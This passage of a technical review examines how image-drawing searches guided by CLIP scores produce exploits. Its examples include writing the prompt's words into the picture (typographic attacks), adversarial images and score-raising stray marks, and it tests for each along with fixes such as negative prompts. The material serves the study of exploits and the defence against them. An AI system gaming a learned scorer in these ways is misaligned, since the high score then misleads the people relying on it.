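Tian and Ha ran three comparisons that kept the triangles the same and changed the search method. In the first, they tested PGPE with ClipUp against a basic evolutionary method at copying a target image with 50 triangles. The basic method made random mutations and used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse picture early on to avoid getting stuck. After 10,000 iterations, PGPE scored 99.62 per cent and the basic method 97.23 per cent, where the score is 100 minus the remaining pixel error. The basic method's error was therefore about seven times as large. Even after 56 times as many iterations, it had not matched PGPE's score.

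That result clearly favors PGPE on quality, but it shows less about efficiency, because each PGPE iteration scores a whole population of pictures. If the basic method scores one new picture per iteration, as Alsing's program for copying the *Mona Lisa* did, then PGPE with any population above 56 scored more pictures in its 10,000 iterations than the basic method did in 560,000. The test also used pixel error, so it doesn't directly show how the two methods would compare with CLIP.

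The second comparison was between PGPE and gradient descent, again copying a target but with 200 triangles. PGPE did slightly better. It used large triangles for the background and small ones for detail, while gradient descent added textures that the target did not have, especially in the background. Tian and Ha argue that evolution mainly adjusts where the triangles go and gradient descent mainly adjusts how their transparent colours mix.

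The renderer may have contributed to this. It samples each pixel at a point, so colour gradients are straightforward, but position gradients depend on how it treats edges. If the position gradients were poor, gradient descent would have relied on colour.

The third comparison used CLIP and text prompts, with 200 triangles for both methods. Tian and Ha judged the pictures only by eye, without scores or outside judges. To them, both methods' pictures fitted the prompts, but PGPE's had clearer shapes and boundaries. They describe the gradient version as "reasonably working" and say that combining a renderer's gradients with CLIP's usually takes more study. The result is best read as a difference in style between one developed method and one quick alternative, and Tian and Ha leave the general question open.

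More recent figures come from diffusion models, which produce a picture by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Evolutionary Algorithms*, searched for starting noise that led to higher-scoring pictures. They gave each method 15 steps on 200 prompts. The best pictures' CLIP scores, apparently multiplied by 100, averaged 38.8 for a genetic algorithm called CoSyNE, 37.1 for PGPE and 26.2 for a gradient method, Direct Noise Optimization.

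The evolutionary methods used 16 candidates per step, so they could choose from about 240 pictures, while the gradient method had one candidate. Random sampling with the same allowance also reached 37.1, so most of their lead over the gradient method came from trying more pictures, and PGPE did no better than chance in this short test. Jajal and colleagues say that gradient methods would do better with enough time. The gradient method needed between 2.2 and 4.1 times as much memory as the evolutionary methods.

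### Does using only the scores limit exploits?

Gradient descent gets far more detail from CLIP than evolution does. Each backward pass gives a slope for each of the 150,528 colour values in a picture of CLIP's usual size, so a program that changes pixels can combine thousands of faint adjustments that mean nothing to a person. Evolution's random changes are much less likely to find such combinations. A small random change to n numbers typically has about 1/√n of the effect of an equally large change in the best direction. That is about 1/388 for the colour values, but about 1/22 for the 500 numbers that describe a 50-triangle drawing.

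The handicap is therefore much smaller for shapes, and so is any protection it gives. Shapes also limit what gradient descent can do with the detail it gets. The chain rule adds up the slopes of all the pixels a triangle affects into ten numbers, and the program can't adjust those pixels one by one.

PGPE might also resist some exploits, because it maximizes the average score over random variations of the current drawing, not just the score of that drawing. An exploit that works only when every edge is in exactly the right place would fail in most of the variations, so it would add little to the average. This protection should weaken as the spread narrows, because with enough pairs and a small spread, PGPE's estimate approaches the same gradient that CLIPDraw calculates. It also does nothing against exploits that survive small changes, such as a legible word.

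Fernando and colleagues remark that backpropagation, which calculates slopes backward through a network, can probe the scoring network in finer detail. They use this to explain why pictures from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator learns to fool a second network, look more like photographs than like paintings. Their remark is about style, and they do not claim that evolution avoids exploits.

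Their own results show that evolution can exploit CLIP too, since it produced their adversarial pixel images. It also produced the patterns that fooled Nguyen and colleagues' image classifier. In a run for the prompt "scream", the score kept rising while the picture looked less and less like a scream. Both evolution and CLIPDraw's gradient descent needed random distortions to guard against this.

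Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of evolution and gradient descent on drawings made of shapes, although one from 2025 or 2026 could easily have escaped notice. The closest experiment is in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, Kun and colleagues, 2023), which set out to deceive CLIP with a single image that it would match to the titles of ten famous paintings at once. The paper tried two gradient methods and CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that uses only scores. The last row of the table gives the scores of the real paintings with their own titles.

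| Image | What the search could change | Rounds | Score on the ten titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from random noise | Every pixel freely | 1,000 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Gradient descent from an existing picture | Every pixel, by at most 15 brightness levels out of 255 | 1,000 | 0.45 to 0.49 |
| CMA-ES | 7,056 inputs to an image decoder | 18,000 | 0.32 to 0.38 |
| The real paintings | – | – | 0.27 to 0.33 |

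The method without gradients scored lowest by a wide margin, even though it evaluated about 31 pictures per round, or 558,000 in all. It adjusted 7,056 numbers, which the decoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion turned into a picture, whereas the gradient methods adjusted more than 300,000 colour values directly. Freiberger and colleagues name both the narrower space and the missing gradients as likely reasons for the lower scores, but the experiment can't separate the two. They used the decoder because they considered the pixel space too large for an evolution strategy. When a search without gradients seems cautious, the smaller encoding that usually comes with it may be part of the reason.

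The CMA-ES image scored lower, but still at least as high as the real paintings did on their own titles. In a second test, Freiberger and colleagues targeted 25 ImageNet categories and counted how many real photographs from those categories scored lower than the fooling image. The image made by gradient descent from noise outscored 99.92 per cent of the photographs, and the one made by CMA-ES outscored 97.92 per cent. Someone searching a picture library for those categories would have found either image near the top of the results.

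Jajal and colleagues saw something similar with a different score. When they rewarded pictures for compressing into small JPEG files, one version of PGPE got the average best file down to 18.3 kilobytes, far smaller than any other method. Many of its pictures left out important parts of the prompt, and they suspect reward hacking, their term for an exploit. The omissions are not very surprising, because file size is a much cruder target than CLIP and doesn't measure whether a picture follows the prompt. The gradient method's files were still 94.6 kilobytes after the same 15 steps, so it had made too little progress on the score for its pictures to be a useful comparison.

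The same problem would affect a simple comparison of PGPE and CLIPDraw. If PGPE produced fewer nonsensical drawings after 250 rounds, that could be because it had not yet raised the score as far as CLIPDraw had. A fair test would use the same shapes, renderer, scorer and random distortions for both methods, and compare drawings that had reached the same score. People who did not know the prompts would then say what they saw.

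## When a high score is an exploit

A disappointing drawing is not automatically an exploit. Three outcomes are easy to confuse:

- In a failed search, the score stays low and the picture is poor. A longer run, a better search method or more shapes might help.
- In an unexpected but fair depiction, the score is high and the picture shows the subject, though not in the way the user had in mind.
- In an exploit, the score is high but the picture does not fairly depict the subject. A better search method won't help, because the search is already succeeding at its task.

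For the prompt "a painting of a starry night sky", Frans and colleagues' CLIPDraw drew a sky with a moon and a few stars, and also a painter at a canvas covered in swirls like Van Gogh's. Few people would have planned that picture, but it is a fair depiction of the prompt.

What counts as a high score depends on the prompt. Over ten runs each, CLIPDraw averaged 0.376 for a drawing of a cat and 0.507 for a watercolour of a firetruck. A score of 0.40 would be unusually good for the cat and poor for the firetruck. A fair comparison uses other pictures scored against the same prompt, such as earlier runs or real images of the subject.

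A high-scoring picture can be ugly without being an exploit. Frans and colleagues warn that a picture can match CLIP's target closely and still look "messy and ugly" to a person. A messy horse that everyone recognizes as a horse is still a fair depiction.

### Asking people what they see

The most direct test is to show the picture to people who do not know the prompt and ask them to name the subject. The wording of the question matters a great deal. White's students had an easier task, because they only had to choose from four words. It is easier still to see the subject after being told what it is. The 2019 essay *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks* notes that people looking at White's prints could sometimes see what had triggered the classifier only after learning its label, as with many of Nguyen and colleagues' evolved pictures.

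Two groups of psychologists reached very different conclusions about how often people and networks agree on such images. In the first experiment of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, people rejected the network's label in favour of a random one for only 3 of 48 images. This suggests that people can usually work out what a network will call a picture. A later paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement was weak and varied widely between people and images. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the limited choice of answers. Agreement fell to near chance when the experiments controlled for this and other details of the design.

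The choice of answers can matter when people are asked to identify a picture. The orange and blue of Nguyen and colleagues' "starfish" are enough to pick "starfish" over "tripod", but they would be little help in choosing between "starfish" and "goldfish". Asking people to name the picture without choices avoids this problem, but it is harsh on sparse drawings, since someone might call a good drawing of a tick "some kind of beetle". A reasonable compromise is to offer wrong answers that share the subject's colours and general shape.

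Recognition also misses errors of detail. If the prompt asks for two sheep and the drawing has five, people will still say "sheep".

### New distortions

Another test is to score copies of the finished picture that have been distorted in ways the search did not use. If the score depends on the exact position of edges, a slight blur or rotation should lower it sharply.

Frans and colleagues did something close to this when they averaged each drawing's score over 64 randomly distorted copies. This exposed the drawings they had made without distortions, which no longer scored highly. The test is weaker for their ordinary drawings because, although the 64 copies were new, the search had already adjusted those drawings to score well under what were apparently the same kinds of crops and changes of perspective.

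Distortions can also lower the score of a fair depiction, so a drop alone doesn't show that an image is an exploit. For example, the score should fall if a crop removes the hat from a drawing of "Sheep wearing a top hat". One way to allow for this is to apply the same distortions to an ordinary picture of the subject and compare the two drops.

A score that stays high after changes to the image shows only that whatever CLIP responds to is robust to those changes. Large areas of orange and blue remain orange and blue after blurring, rotation and most crops, whether or not they depict a starfish.

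### A second scorer

If a search has found a quirk of one network, a different network should give the image a lower score. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 1,000 of their evolved images from each classifier. Two classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same top label to 64.4 per cent of the images on average, but both gave that label at least 99 per cent confidence for only about 6 per cent of the images. Two classifiers of different designs gave the same top label to between 17 and 21 per cent.

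Many of the images were therefore fitted to one network. But even the lowest figure is far above the one in a thousand expected from random guessing among ImageNet's categories. The second classifier gave the same label to a substantial minority of pictures that were mostly unrecognizable to people. The later of the two psychology papers similarly found that people seldom agreed with the label even when several networks gave it with high confidence.

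*VectorFusion* (2022), which introduced a program that draws with shapes under the guidance of an image generator, also tested CLIPDraw. It measured R-precision, the share of drawings for which a scorer ranks the right caption above the others. CLIPDraw's drawings reached 85.2 per cent when the scorer was one of OpenAI's CLIP models, and still reached 77.3 per cent when it was OpenCLIP, a model of similar design that other researchers trained on different data. *VectorFusion* nevertheless calls the drawings messy and their scores "artificially high".

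These figures have two possible explanations. The drawings may depict their subjects clearly enough for both scorers to identify them, in which case the complaint is about appearance. Or both scorers may respond to the same misleading cues. Asking people to match the drawings to the captions would help distinguish between these explanations.

Two scorers that learn from similar data in similar ways are likely to make the same errors. *SVG-Score* (Cipriano, Zini and colleagues, 2026) altered the captions of 200 vector graphics, one kind of detail at a time. CLIP's score barely moved when the number of objects changed or a spatial term was replaced with its opposite, and it moved only slightly more when the colours changed. A second scorer that is also insensitive to these details cannot reveal CLIP's mistakes about them.

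Cipriano and colleagues also compared scorers with human ratings of how well vector graphics matched their captions. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.43 for a small CLIP model and 0.50 for a larger one, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. As in Hessel and colleagues' tests, nobody had adjusted the pictures to raise their CLIP scores.

An error in a drawing is an exploit only if it raises the CLIP score. If a third sheep has no effect on the score, the search favors neither adding nor removing it.

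White tested his drawing of an eye on Google's commercial image-recognition service, whose training data he did not know. The service returned the labels "Face", "Eye", "Eyebrow" and "Eyelash". This is good evidence that the drawing does not depend on a quirk of White's own networks, though it can't show whether people would also see an eye.

### Why writing passes the automatic tests

Suppose the prompt is "apple" and the search writes APPLE in large letters instead of drawing the fruit. The word stays legible under moderate blur and changes of perspective, and many crops leave enough of it to read, so the score stays high. A second scorer trained on captioned web images has probably also learned to connect the written word with the caption, so the drawing passes that test too.

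Even the test with people can go wrong here, because they will read the word and answer "apple". They have to be asked what the picture shows apart from any writing. If the prompt were "a shop sign that reads APPLE", the same letters would be part of a fair depiction.

### The scream that got worse

The "scream" run in *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders* is unusually informative because its earlier pictures can be compared with its later ones. The score kept rising as the likeness faded, so the search had not stalled. The encoding could also produce a better picture, since the program had already drawn one. The most likely reason for the decline is therefore the score itself. A user who saw only the last picture and its score would have thought the search had succeeded, though with a strange result.

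This is one run, and Fernando and colleagues judged the likeness themselves. The prompt "Scream" is also ambiguous, since it could mean a person screaming, Edvard Munch's painting or a series of horror films. A picture could in principle become less like one of these and more like another. To check, one could save pictures at regular intervals during a run, shuffle them, and ask people who don't know the prompt what each one shows. If recognition peaks early and then falls while the score climbs, the later gains are very likely exploits.

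### The purple marks on the apple

Fernando and colleagues removed the marks from an evolved picture of an apple one at a time to see which ones affected its score. They found that the score depended on the stem and the red top, but also on two purple marks that don't belong on an apple.

Removing a stray mark and scoring the picture again gives more information than looking at the finished picture. The mark may be harmless, left over from the random start because nothing caused the search to remove it. If the score falls without it, CLIP or a similar scorer was responding to it.

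The method can mislead when two marks have the same effect on the score. Suppose a drawing scores 0.30. Removing either mark A or mark B leaves the score at 0.30, but removing both lowers it to 0.24. A program that tries A first sees no change and leaves A out. Removing B then lowers the score to 0.24, so B seems essential. Starting with B would make A seem essential instead. Testing marks in pairs, or repeating the process in different orders, would reveal the overlap, although a drawing with 100 marks has 4,950 pairs to test.

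The published account of the apple is also inconsistent. The text describes the stem, the red top and the purple marks, but the figure's caption describes an apple tree with a main apple, leaves and a trunk. If the picture shows a tree, the purple marks might belong in the scene. The case illustrates well how to look for an exploit, but it is a single picture with an uncertain description.

The apple also shows why it is often better to label individual marks as exploits than the whole picture. The stem and red top raise the score by depicting part of an apple, while the purple marks seem to raise it without depicting anything relevant. The drawing could be immediately recognizable as an apple and still contain an exploit.

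### When the odd solution is the point

Artists have good reason to object to this. A score that rises for unexpected reasons can lead to pictures nobody would have thought of, and art doesn't generally require a recognizable subject. Fernando and colleagues write that there seem to be "almost as many artistic methods as there are artists", and say they particularly liked the strokes in a picture of a tiger. Frans and colleagues include writing the prompt's words in the picture among CLIPDraw's "creative techniques".

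Pictures made to satisfy a classifier have also succeeded as art. The University of Wyoming Art Museum accepted some of Nguyen and colleagues' evolved images in a selective competition and displayed them. *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art* connects White's prints with abstract painting such as Richard Diebenkorn's *Ocean Park* series, whose colours and layout suggest a sunny coast without depicting one. On this view, a drawing can evoke its subject through a few colours and shapes, and should not be judged by whether people can name it.

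A high score is not evidence of creativity. Zammit, Liapis and Yannakakis argue in *Seeding Diversity into AI Art* that a program which only makes its output conform to a body of images or text does not meet the criteria for being creative, partly because it does not account for how a new picture differs from its earlier ones. An exploit may be surprising the first time, but a search that repeats it across prompts is not producing anything new.

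The artistic objection is strongest where the prompt leaves room for interpretation. CLIPDraw's picture for "Fast Food" contains hamburgers, a McDonald's logo and two joggers in a race. The joggers make a decent pun in an illustration, but they are a mistake if the user wanted a picture for a menu. Whether the drawing is a fair depiction therefore depends partly on what the user meant.

Whether the joggers raise the drawing's score for "Fast Food" does not depend on the user's taste, and it needs separate evidence. Frans and colleagues report that CLIP's closest words for the picture include both "jogging" and "hamburger". This shows that CLIP detects the joggers, but not that they raise the score. They could even lower it slightly, if the search never found a way to remove them. Scoring the drawing with and without the joggers would settle this. If they do raise the score, they are an exploit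 only for a user who did not want the pun, such as someone who wanted a menu.

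## Writing the prompt's words into the picture

CLIPDraw's drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" has letters resembling "Yeti" in the top right corner. In its drawing for "Third Eye", words resembling "third" and "eye" are scattered across the canvas. The prompt "Hashtag" produced many copies of the word "hashtag", and "What do you look like, CLIPDraw?" produced a smiling face followed by text resembling "CLIPDRAW".

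Frans and colleagues call this a tendency but don't count how often it happens. They chose these pictures to show the behaviour, so we can't estimate its rate from them. They also knew the prompts, which makes a word like "Yeti" easier to find in a scribble. They could have read a single word into marks in a corner, but chance is a poor explanation for a canvas covered in "hashtag".

Some of the lettering does not spell the prompt. The prompt "Translation" produced characters that look English and Japanese. The Japanese word for bicycle produced something like a Google Maps screenshot, with a Japanese-looking character in the corner. That drawing seems to reflect the prompt's script, or a place where the script is common, but not the word itself.

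### Why CLIP reads

CLIP learned from pictures and captions on the web, where captions often repeat words visible in the picture. For example, a bookshop's photograph of a novel shows the title on the cover, and the caption repeats it. A network that recognizes the letters can match the picture to its caption without learning anything about what the picture shows.

In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) measured how often captions repeat words shown in the image. They ran text-recognition software over nearly 2 billion images in LAION-2B, a public collection of captioned web images that other researchers have used to train models like CLIP. About 55 per cent of the images contained text. In 61 per cent of those, at least one word in the image also appeared in the caption.

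The makers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to discard image-caption pairs that scored below 0.28, so if CLIP favours pictures that contain words from their captions, the filter will have kept too many of them. Lin and colleagues therefore also examined Conceptual 12M, whose makers selected images by fixed rules, without CLIP. There, 37 per cent of the images contained text. About 6 per cent of all caption words appeared in the picture, which is less than the 15 per cent in LAION-2B but still substantial.

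To test whether such pairs teach a model to read, Lin and colleagues trained small CLIP-style models on 3 million pairs each. The model trained only on images containing text matched printed words to their spelling better than models trained on random images or on images without text. But it was much worse at recognizing objects, with 7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet against 23 per cent for the model trained on images without text.

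The effect was already known in OpenAI's own model. In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues found single units in CLIP's image encoder that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which they called multimodal neurons. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) recounts the best-known demonstration from that work, in which a sheet of paper with the name of an Apple gadget, attached to a real apple, shifted the model's answer from the fruit towards the gadget. Researchers now call this a typographic attack.

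Materzyńska and colleagues then tested whether CLIP recognizes only familiar words. They gave it pictures of single words on a white background and had it pick the matching string out of 20,000. It was right 76 per cent of the time for real English words and 62 per cent for random strings of three to eight letters. It had probably never seen most of the random strings, so it must be doing something like reading letter by letter.

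CLIP also associates images of a written word with images of the thing it names. Materzyńska and colleagues used only the image encoder to match ImageNet photographs to pictures of the category names. CLIP chose the correct name from 1,000 about 11 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent expected by chance and 57 per cent when the names were ordinary text. For a drawing program, the direct match between letters and prompt is therefore likely to matter more than any resemblance CLIP finds between the letters and the object.

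### What a word is worth

Lin and colleagues rendered common words on plain backgrounds and scored each picture against the word it contained. The average score with OpenAI's CLIP was 0.317. Web images without text averaged 0.322 against their own captions, even after the 0.28 filter had removed the poor matches. A search that drew only the prompt's words could therefore score about as well as an ordinary captioned web image.

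CLIPDraw's drawings score higher than that, and those for "Third Eye" averaged 0.436. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differ from Lin and colleagues' words and a search can probably find lettering that scores higher than a standard font. But it suggests why CLIPDraw adds words to a picture instead of filling the canvas with them. A word is easy to add, and a good drawing with a word in it may score higher than the drawing or the word alone.

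The size of that supplement is harder to measure. When Lin and colleagues painted over all the text in web images, the mean score fell from 0.336 to 0.297. To control for the damage that painting-over itself does, they also painted over the places where other images had text, which lowered the score only to 0.326. The text therefore added about 0.03 on average. Some images scored higher without their text, because words unrelated to the caption, such as a watermark or a name on a bag, can lower the match.

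Two further observations fit the way CLIPDraw places words in its pictures. Large text did not usually score higher than small text in LAION-2B, so a word in a corner may be enough. Scores for two-word phrases gradually fell once the phrases became very long, which Lin and colleagues take as a sign that CLIP recognizes text word by word. If so, "third" and "eye" need not be next to each other. Scattering them also makes a random crop likely to contain at least one.

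None of this proves that the letters in the yeti drawing raised its score, and Frans and colleagues report no test with the letters erased.

### Do newer scorers still respond to writing?

For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) photographed objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated word written on it, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They collected 1,162 of these photographs and made two more versions of each, one with the word covered up and one with the word printed digitally on the note. Each of 99 image-text scorers had to choose between the object's name and the unrelated word, so guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. On average, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points and the printed word by 36.

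| Model | No word | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, small (ViT-B-32) | 96% | 61% | 34% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, large (ViT-L-14-336) | 99% | 34% | 26% |
| CLIP design trained on LAION-2B (ViT-B-32) | 98% | 75% | 56% |
| SigLIP, a later family of scorers (ViT-B-16) | 99% | 81% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, a chat model that accepts images | 99% | 97% | 95% |

The large OpenAI model matched images to the written word about twice as often as to the object shown. Westerhoff and colleagues found no clear link between a scorer's size and its resistance to written words, but training data mattered. One network design scored 89 per cent on the handwritten notes after training on an unfiltered web collection, and 71 per cent after training on images selected by a filter based on OpenAI's CLIP. Filtering with CLIP seems to pass its weakness on to models trained on the selected images.

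Researchers still treated the problem as unsolved in 2026. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) calls irrelevant text in images a critical failure of CLIP models and reduces its effect by intervening in the parts of the image encoder that respond most to words. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, also suppress selected parts of the encoder. They report gains of up to 46.9 per cent across five CLIP variants and four collections of misleading images, with a loss of at most 1 per cent on ordinary images. *Dyslexify* (2025) lists earlier repairs, including retraining the model, projecting its vectors into a smaller space and adding a learned piece of text to the prompt.

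In these tests the written word contradicts the object, whereas in a drawing for "Yeti taking a selfie" the word and the subject both match the prompt. A scorer can correctly identify a clock with "taxi" written beside it and still give a clock a higher score when "clock" is added. SigLIP's 81 per cent therefore means that writing is less likely to override the rest of the picture, but it doesn't show how much a search could gain by labelling its own drawing. A search can also keep adjusting the letters until it finds a form that still raises the score.

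### Which encodings can spell

Letters are easy to draw with strokes. Writing "Yeti" takes about eight simple lines and curves, or 3 per cent of the 256 strokes in a typical CLIPDraw picture, which leaves nearly all the strokes for drawing the yeti itself.

Letters take more shapes to draw when the shapes are transparent triangles. A letter needs narrow bars that stand out from the background, and because Tian and Ha's program caps opacity, each dark bar takes about seven triangles. A capital T would use about 14 of the 50 available, though a fainter letter might be enough for CLIP. Tian and Ha describe human figures in their drawings for "Self" and "Human", and castles in "Walt Disney Land", but these descriptions aren't evidence either way on whether the triangles sometimes form letters.

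The program in *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders* evolves strokes, and it can vary a line's thickness and repeat the line at an angle to give it an italic look. It is therefore able to write words, but only inspecting the pictures could show whether it did.

Frans and colleagues also compared CLIPDraw with two programs that search the inputs of image generators, BigGAN and VQGAN. They state that these programs produce only the kinds of image the generators learned from, and so "cannot achieve techniques such as writing text". This is wrong for VQGAN, because Materzyńska and colleagues used CLIP to steer it and got pictures with legible letters for "peas", "time", "focus" and "police". Frans and colleagues may have seen no letters in their own pictures. BigGAN, which tends to produce a single object from a fixed range of subjects, still plausibly produces text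 less easily.

Materzyńska and colleagues also counted how often lettering appeared in pictures generated for 1,000 English words and 1,000 random strings. They ran text-recognition software on the pictures and counted a picture as lettered if a detected word covered more than a tenth of its area and shared at least two letters with the prompt. Lettering was about 29 percentage points more common with ordinary CLIP than with a version altered to ignore writing, according to their published differences. If the altered version produced almost no lettering, as they indicate, ordinary CLIP produced it in roughly three out of ten pictures.

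This is the closest available figure for how often the exploit occurs, but it doesn't apply to CLIPDraw. The prompts were single words or nonsense, and nonsense was more likely to produce text, presumably because there was nothing else to draw. The count included misspelled words but excluded small text, so it would have missed a small "Yeti" in a corner.

### People found the same shortcut

In March 2021 the software company Roboflow and its partner Booste ran an online game called paint.wtf. Players drew a prompt such as "a giraffe in the arctic" in a browser tool resembling Microsoft Paint, and the game ranked each drawing by its CLIP score. According to Roboflow (2021), players discovered early that they could rank fairly high by writing the prompt on the canvas.

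Nelson (2023), one of Roboflow's founders, reports in his talk *120k players in a week* that the prompt "a raccoon driving a tractor" drew 10,187 entries. An entry consisting of the written phrase ranked 81st, in the top 1 per cent, while a drawing he shows for comparison ranked 586th. The winning drawing also included the word "TRACTOR".

Eighty entries beat the bare phrase, and the top one combined words with a picture, as CLIPDraw tends to do. Nobody reports scoring the winning drawing without its word, so its rank can't be credited to the word. But players with no access to CLIP's weights found the shortcut of writing words by looking at a leaderboard, which shows that the shortcut comes from the score and not from any particular search algorithm.

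### Subtracting a score for writing

Roboflow used CLIP to police CLIP, and its accounts describe two different rules. The first appears in Roboflow's *Zero-Shot Content Moderation with OpenAI's New CLIP Model* (2021):

score = similarity to the prompt − similarity to "written letters"

Suppose a drawing without words scores 0.29 for the prompt and 0.17 for "written letters", while a picture of only the written phrase scores 0.32 and 0.26. Subtracting the second score from the first leaves the drawing with 0.12 and the phrase with 0.06, so the order reverses as intended. But an excellent drawing that includes a magazine title might score 0.33 and 0.24. It had the highest original score of the three, but the subtraction leaves it with 0.09, below the plain drawing.

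Roboflow ran into this side effect when a well-drawn entry for "World's Most Fabulous Monster" put the monster on the cover of *Vogue*, where the lettering is part of the joke. Drawings without words can lose points too, because CLIP's similarities are rarely zero. A sketch in thin black lines on white may well lose more than a painting in solid colours because it looks more like a page of handwriting.

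The second rule applies a penalty only if the image matches "An image that contains handwriting" better than it matches the prompt. This spares most drawings, but it can miss the cheating it is meant to catch. A canvas with the prompt "a raccoon driving a tractor" written on it matches that prompt closely. If it matches the handwriting phrase less closely, it receives no penalty. Roboflow admits that the rule needs careful tuning. Neither account gives the share of cheating entries that the penalties caught, or the share of honest ones they harmed.

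### Why the weight matters

CLIPDraw has a similar tool, which Frans and colleagues call a negative prompt. The search raises the drawing's similarity to the main prompt and lowers its similarity to a second phrase, and a weight sets how much the second phrase counts. For "Hashtag" they used the negative prompt "Words and text" at a weight of 0.3 to 1. Starting from the same random strokes, the search produced a drawing with fewer words, though some remained.

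A little algebra shows what the weight does. Scale the vectors for the picture, the prompt and the negative prompt to length 1, and call them p, t and n. With weight w, the penalized score is

p · t − w (p · n) = p · (t − w n)

The right-hand side is an ordinary score against a new target, t − w n. A negative prompt therefore moves the target away from the negative phrase and from everything that phrase has in common with the prompt.

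How far the target moves depends on the weight and on how similar the two phrases are. If their cosine is 0.7, a weight of 0.3 gives a new target that still has a cosine of 0.97 with the original prompt. A weight of 1, which is what Roboflow's subtraction amounts to, lowers that to 0.39, so the search optimizes for something that has little to do with the prompt. If the prompt is itself about writing, so that the phrases have a cosine of 0.85, a weight of 1 lowers the target's cosine with the prompt to 0.27.

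A full subtraction is less dangerous in a game, because people draw what the prompt describes and the formula only ranks the results. A search would optimize the altered score directly. It might lower the penalty by bending letters until CLIP still matches them to the prompt but no longer to "written letters", or by adding marks that make the picture look less like a page of text without depicting the subject.

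The small shift at 0.3 may also help explain why negative prompts often fail. Frans and colleagues show another success, in which penalizing "Purple" and "Red" turned a Japanese torii gate mostly green. But they report that many negative prompts had a negligible effect, and that they could not find a negative prompt, such as "a low-quality drawing", that consistently improved drawings. "Hashtag" is a single pair of pictures that they chose for the paper, so it shows that the penalty can work but not how often. Written instructions did not help chat models either. When Westerhoff and colleagues added an instruction not to be fooled by typographic attacks, the models were about as easy to fool as before.

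### Removing the ability to read

Materzyńska and colleagues changed the scorer instead of penalizing its output. They trained a matrix that shortens CLIP's vectors from 512 numbers to 256. Training moved the vectors for a photograph and a copy with a word printed on it closer together, and moved the vectors for pictures of words away from those for the matching text. An extra loss term kept the matrix close to orthogonal, so it preserved distances and angles as far as the smaller space allowed. Without that term, the generated pictures collapsed into a single red pattern.

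With the full version, the pictures still conveyed many of the prompts but had far less lettering. Some letters remained, and other pictures had a text-like texture that looked more like Asian scripts than the Latin alphabet. Accuracy rose from 49 to 77 per cent on 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels, but fell from 57 to 50 per cent on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Lin and colleagues trained a new model on about 100 million images in which their software had found no text. Its average score for a bare word was 0.163, about half of CLIP's 0.317. Its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 53 per cent against CLIP's 63, but it had a quarter as many training images, so the missing text may not be the cause.

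Materzyńska and colleagues' result is the more useful one for drawing programs because they tested the altered scorer inside a search and counted the letters. However, they used VQGAN, and strokes can form letters more freely. A scorer that cannot recognize written words also cannot be used to check whether a drawn stop sign has the word STOP on it.

### When the subject is writing

Whether writing the prompt's words into the picture is an exploit depends on the subject. Lin and colleagues point out that brand logos and slogans consist largely of words, and a model that ignores those words misses much of the subject.

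The word "Yeti" in the sky is clearly a label, because nothing about a yeti taking a selfie calls for it. The characters in "Translation" are clearly part of the scene, because two scripts side by side are a sensible picture of translation and neither spells the prompt. The role of "CLIPDRAW" under a face is less clear. Portraits sometimes carry the sitter's name, but CLIP can hardly have learned what CLIPDraw looks like, and only the name ties the face to the prompt.

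"Hashtag" is the hardest prompt. A hashtag is normally the sign # followed by a word, so any picture of one will contain text. The sign alone would be a fair depiction, and so would "#sunset" under a photograph of a beach. The plain word "hashtag" only names the thing, like "apple" written on an empty canvas, while "#hashtag" both names a hashtag and is one.

Changing what the writing spells, while keeping the same kind of object, can show whether CLIP is responding to the object's form or to the prompt's words. If "#sunset" and "#travel" score nearly as well as "#hashtag", CLIP is responding to the form of a hashtag. If the score drops sharply, most of it came from repeating the prompt. A stop sign needs a different test because the letters STOP belong on it. Replacing them should lower the score, but adding the words "stop sign" underneath should not raise it.

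The user's purpose can settle whether lettering belongs in a picture when the test can't. Someone who wants a poster may want the title in the picture, but the same letters would ruin an illustration that has to work without words. For the prompt "Hashtag", penalizing "Words and text" removed some of the writing and introduced faces like those in selfies. The result isn't obviously a better picture of a hashtag.

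## Fragments, repeated objects and associated symbols

For the prompt "a realistic painting of a sailboat", CLIPDraw drew an ocean with many sailboats. Frans and colleagues reran it from the same random strokes with "many sailboats" as a negative prompt, and the new drawing had only one sailboat. They report that CLIPDraw's pictures often contain several copies of their subject in different styles, whereas programs based on the image generators BigGAN and VQGAN tend to produce a single object. They give no counts, so this is an impression from looking at drawings.

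The fleet of sailboats is recognizable, but it isn't what the prompt describes. Other drawings show only part of the prompt, or also depict a second meaning of its words. CLIP's score may depend more on which things are in the picture than on how they are arranged. Scoring random crops may also favor drawings that repeat their subject.

### Half of the prompt

In *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, Fernando and colleagues ran their method several times on "tiger in a jungle" with their simpler, one-level encoding. The pictures differed, but the method seemed to focus on the scene's colour and general texture.

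A run with the prompt "cute fluffy dog with a parrot sitting next to it" held competing pictures at once, some mainly of the dog and others mainly of the parrot.

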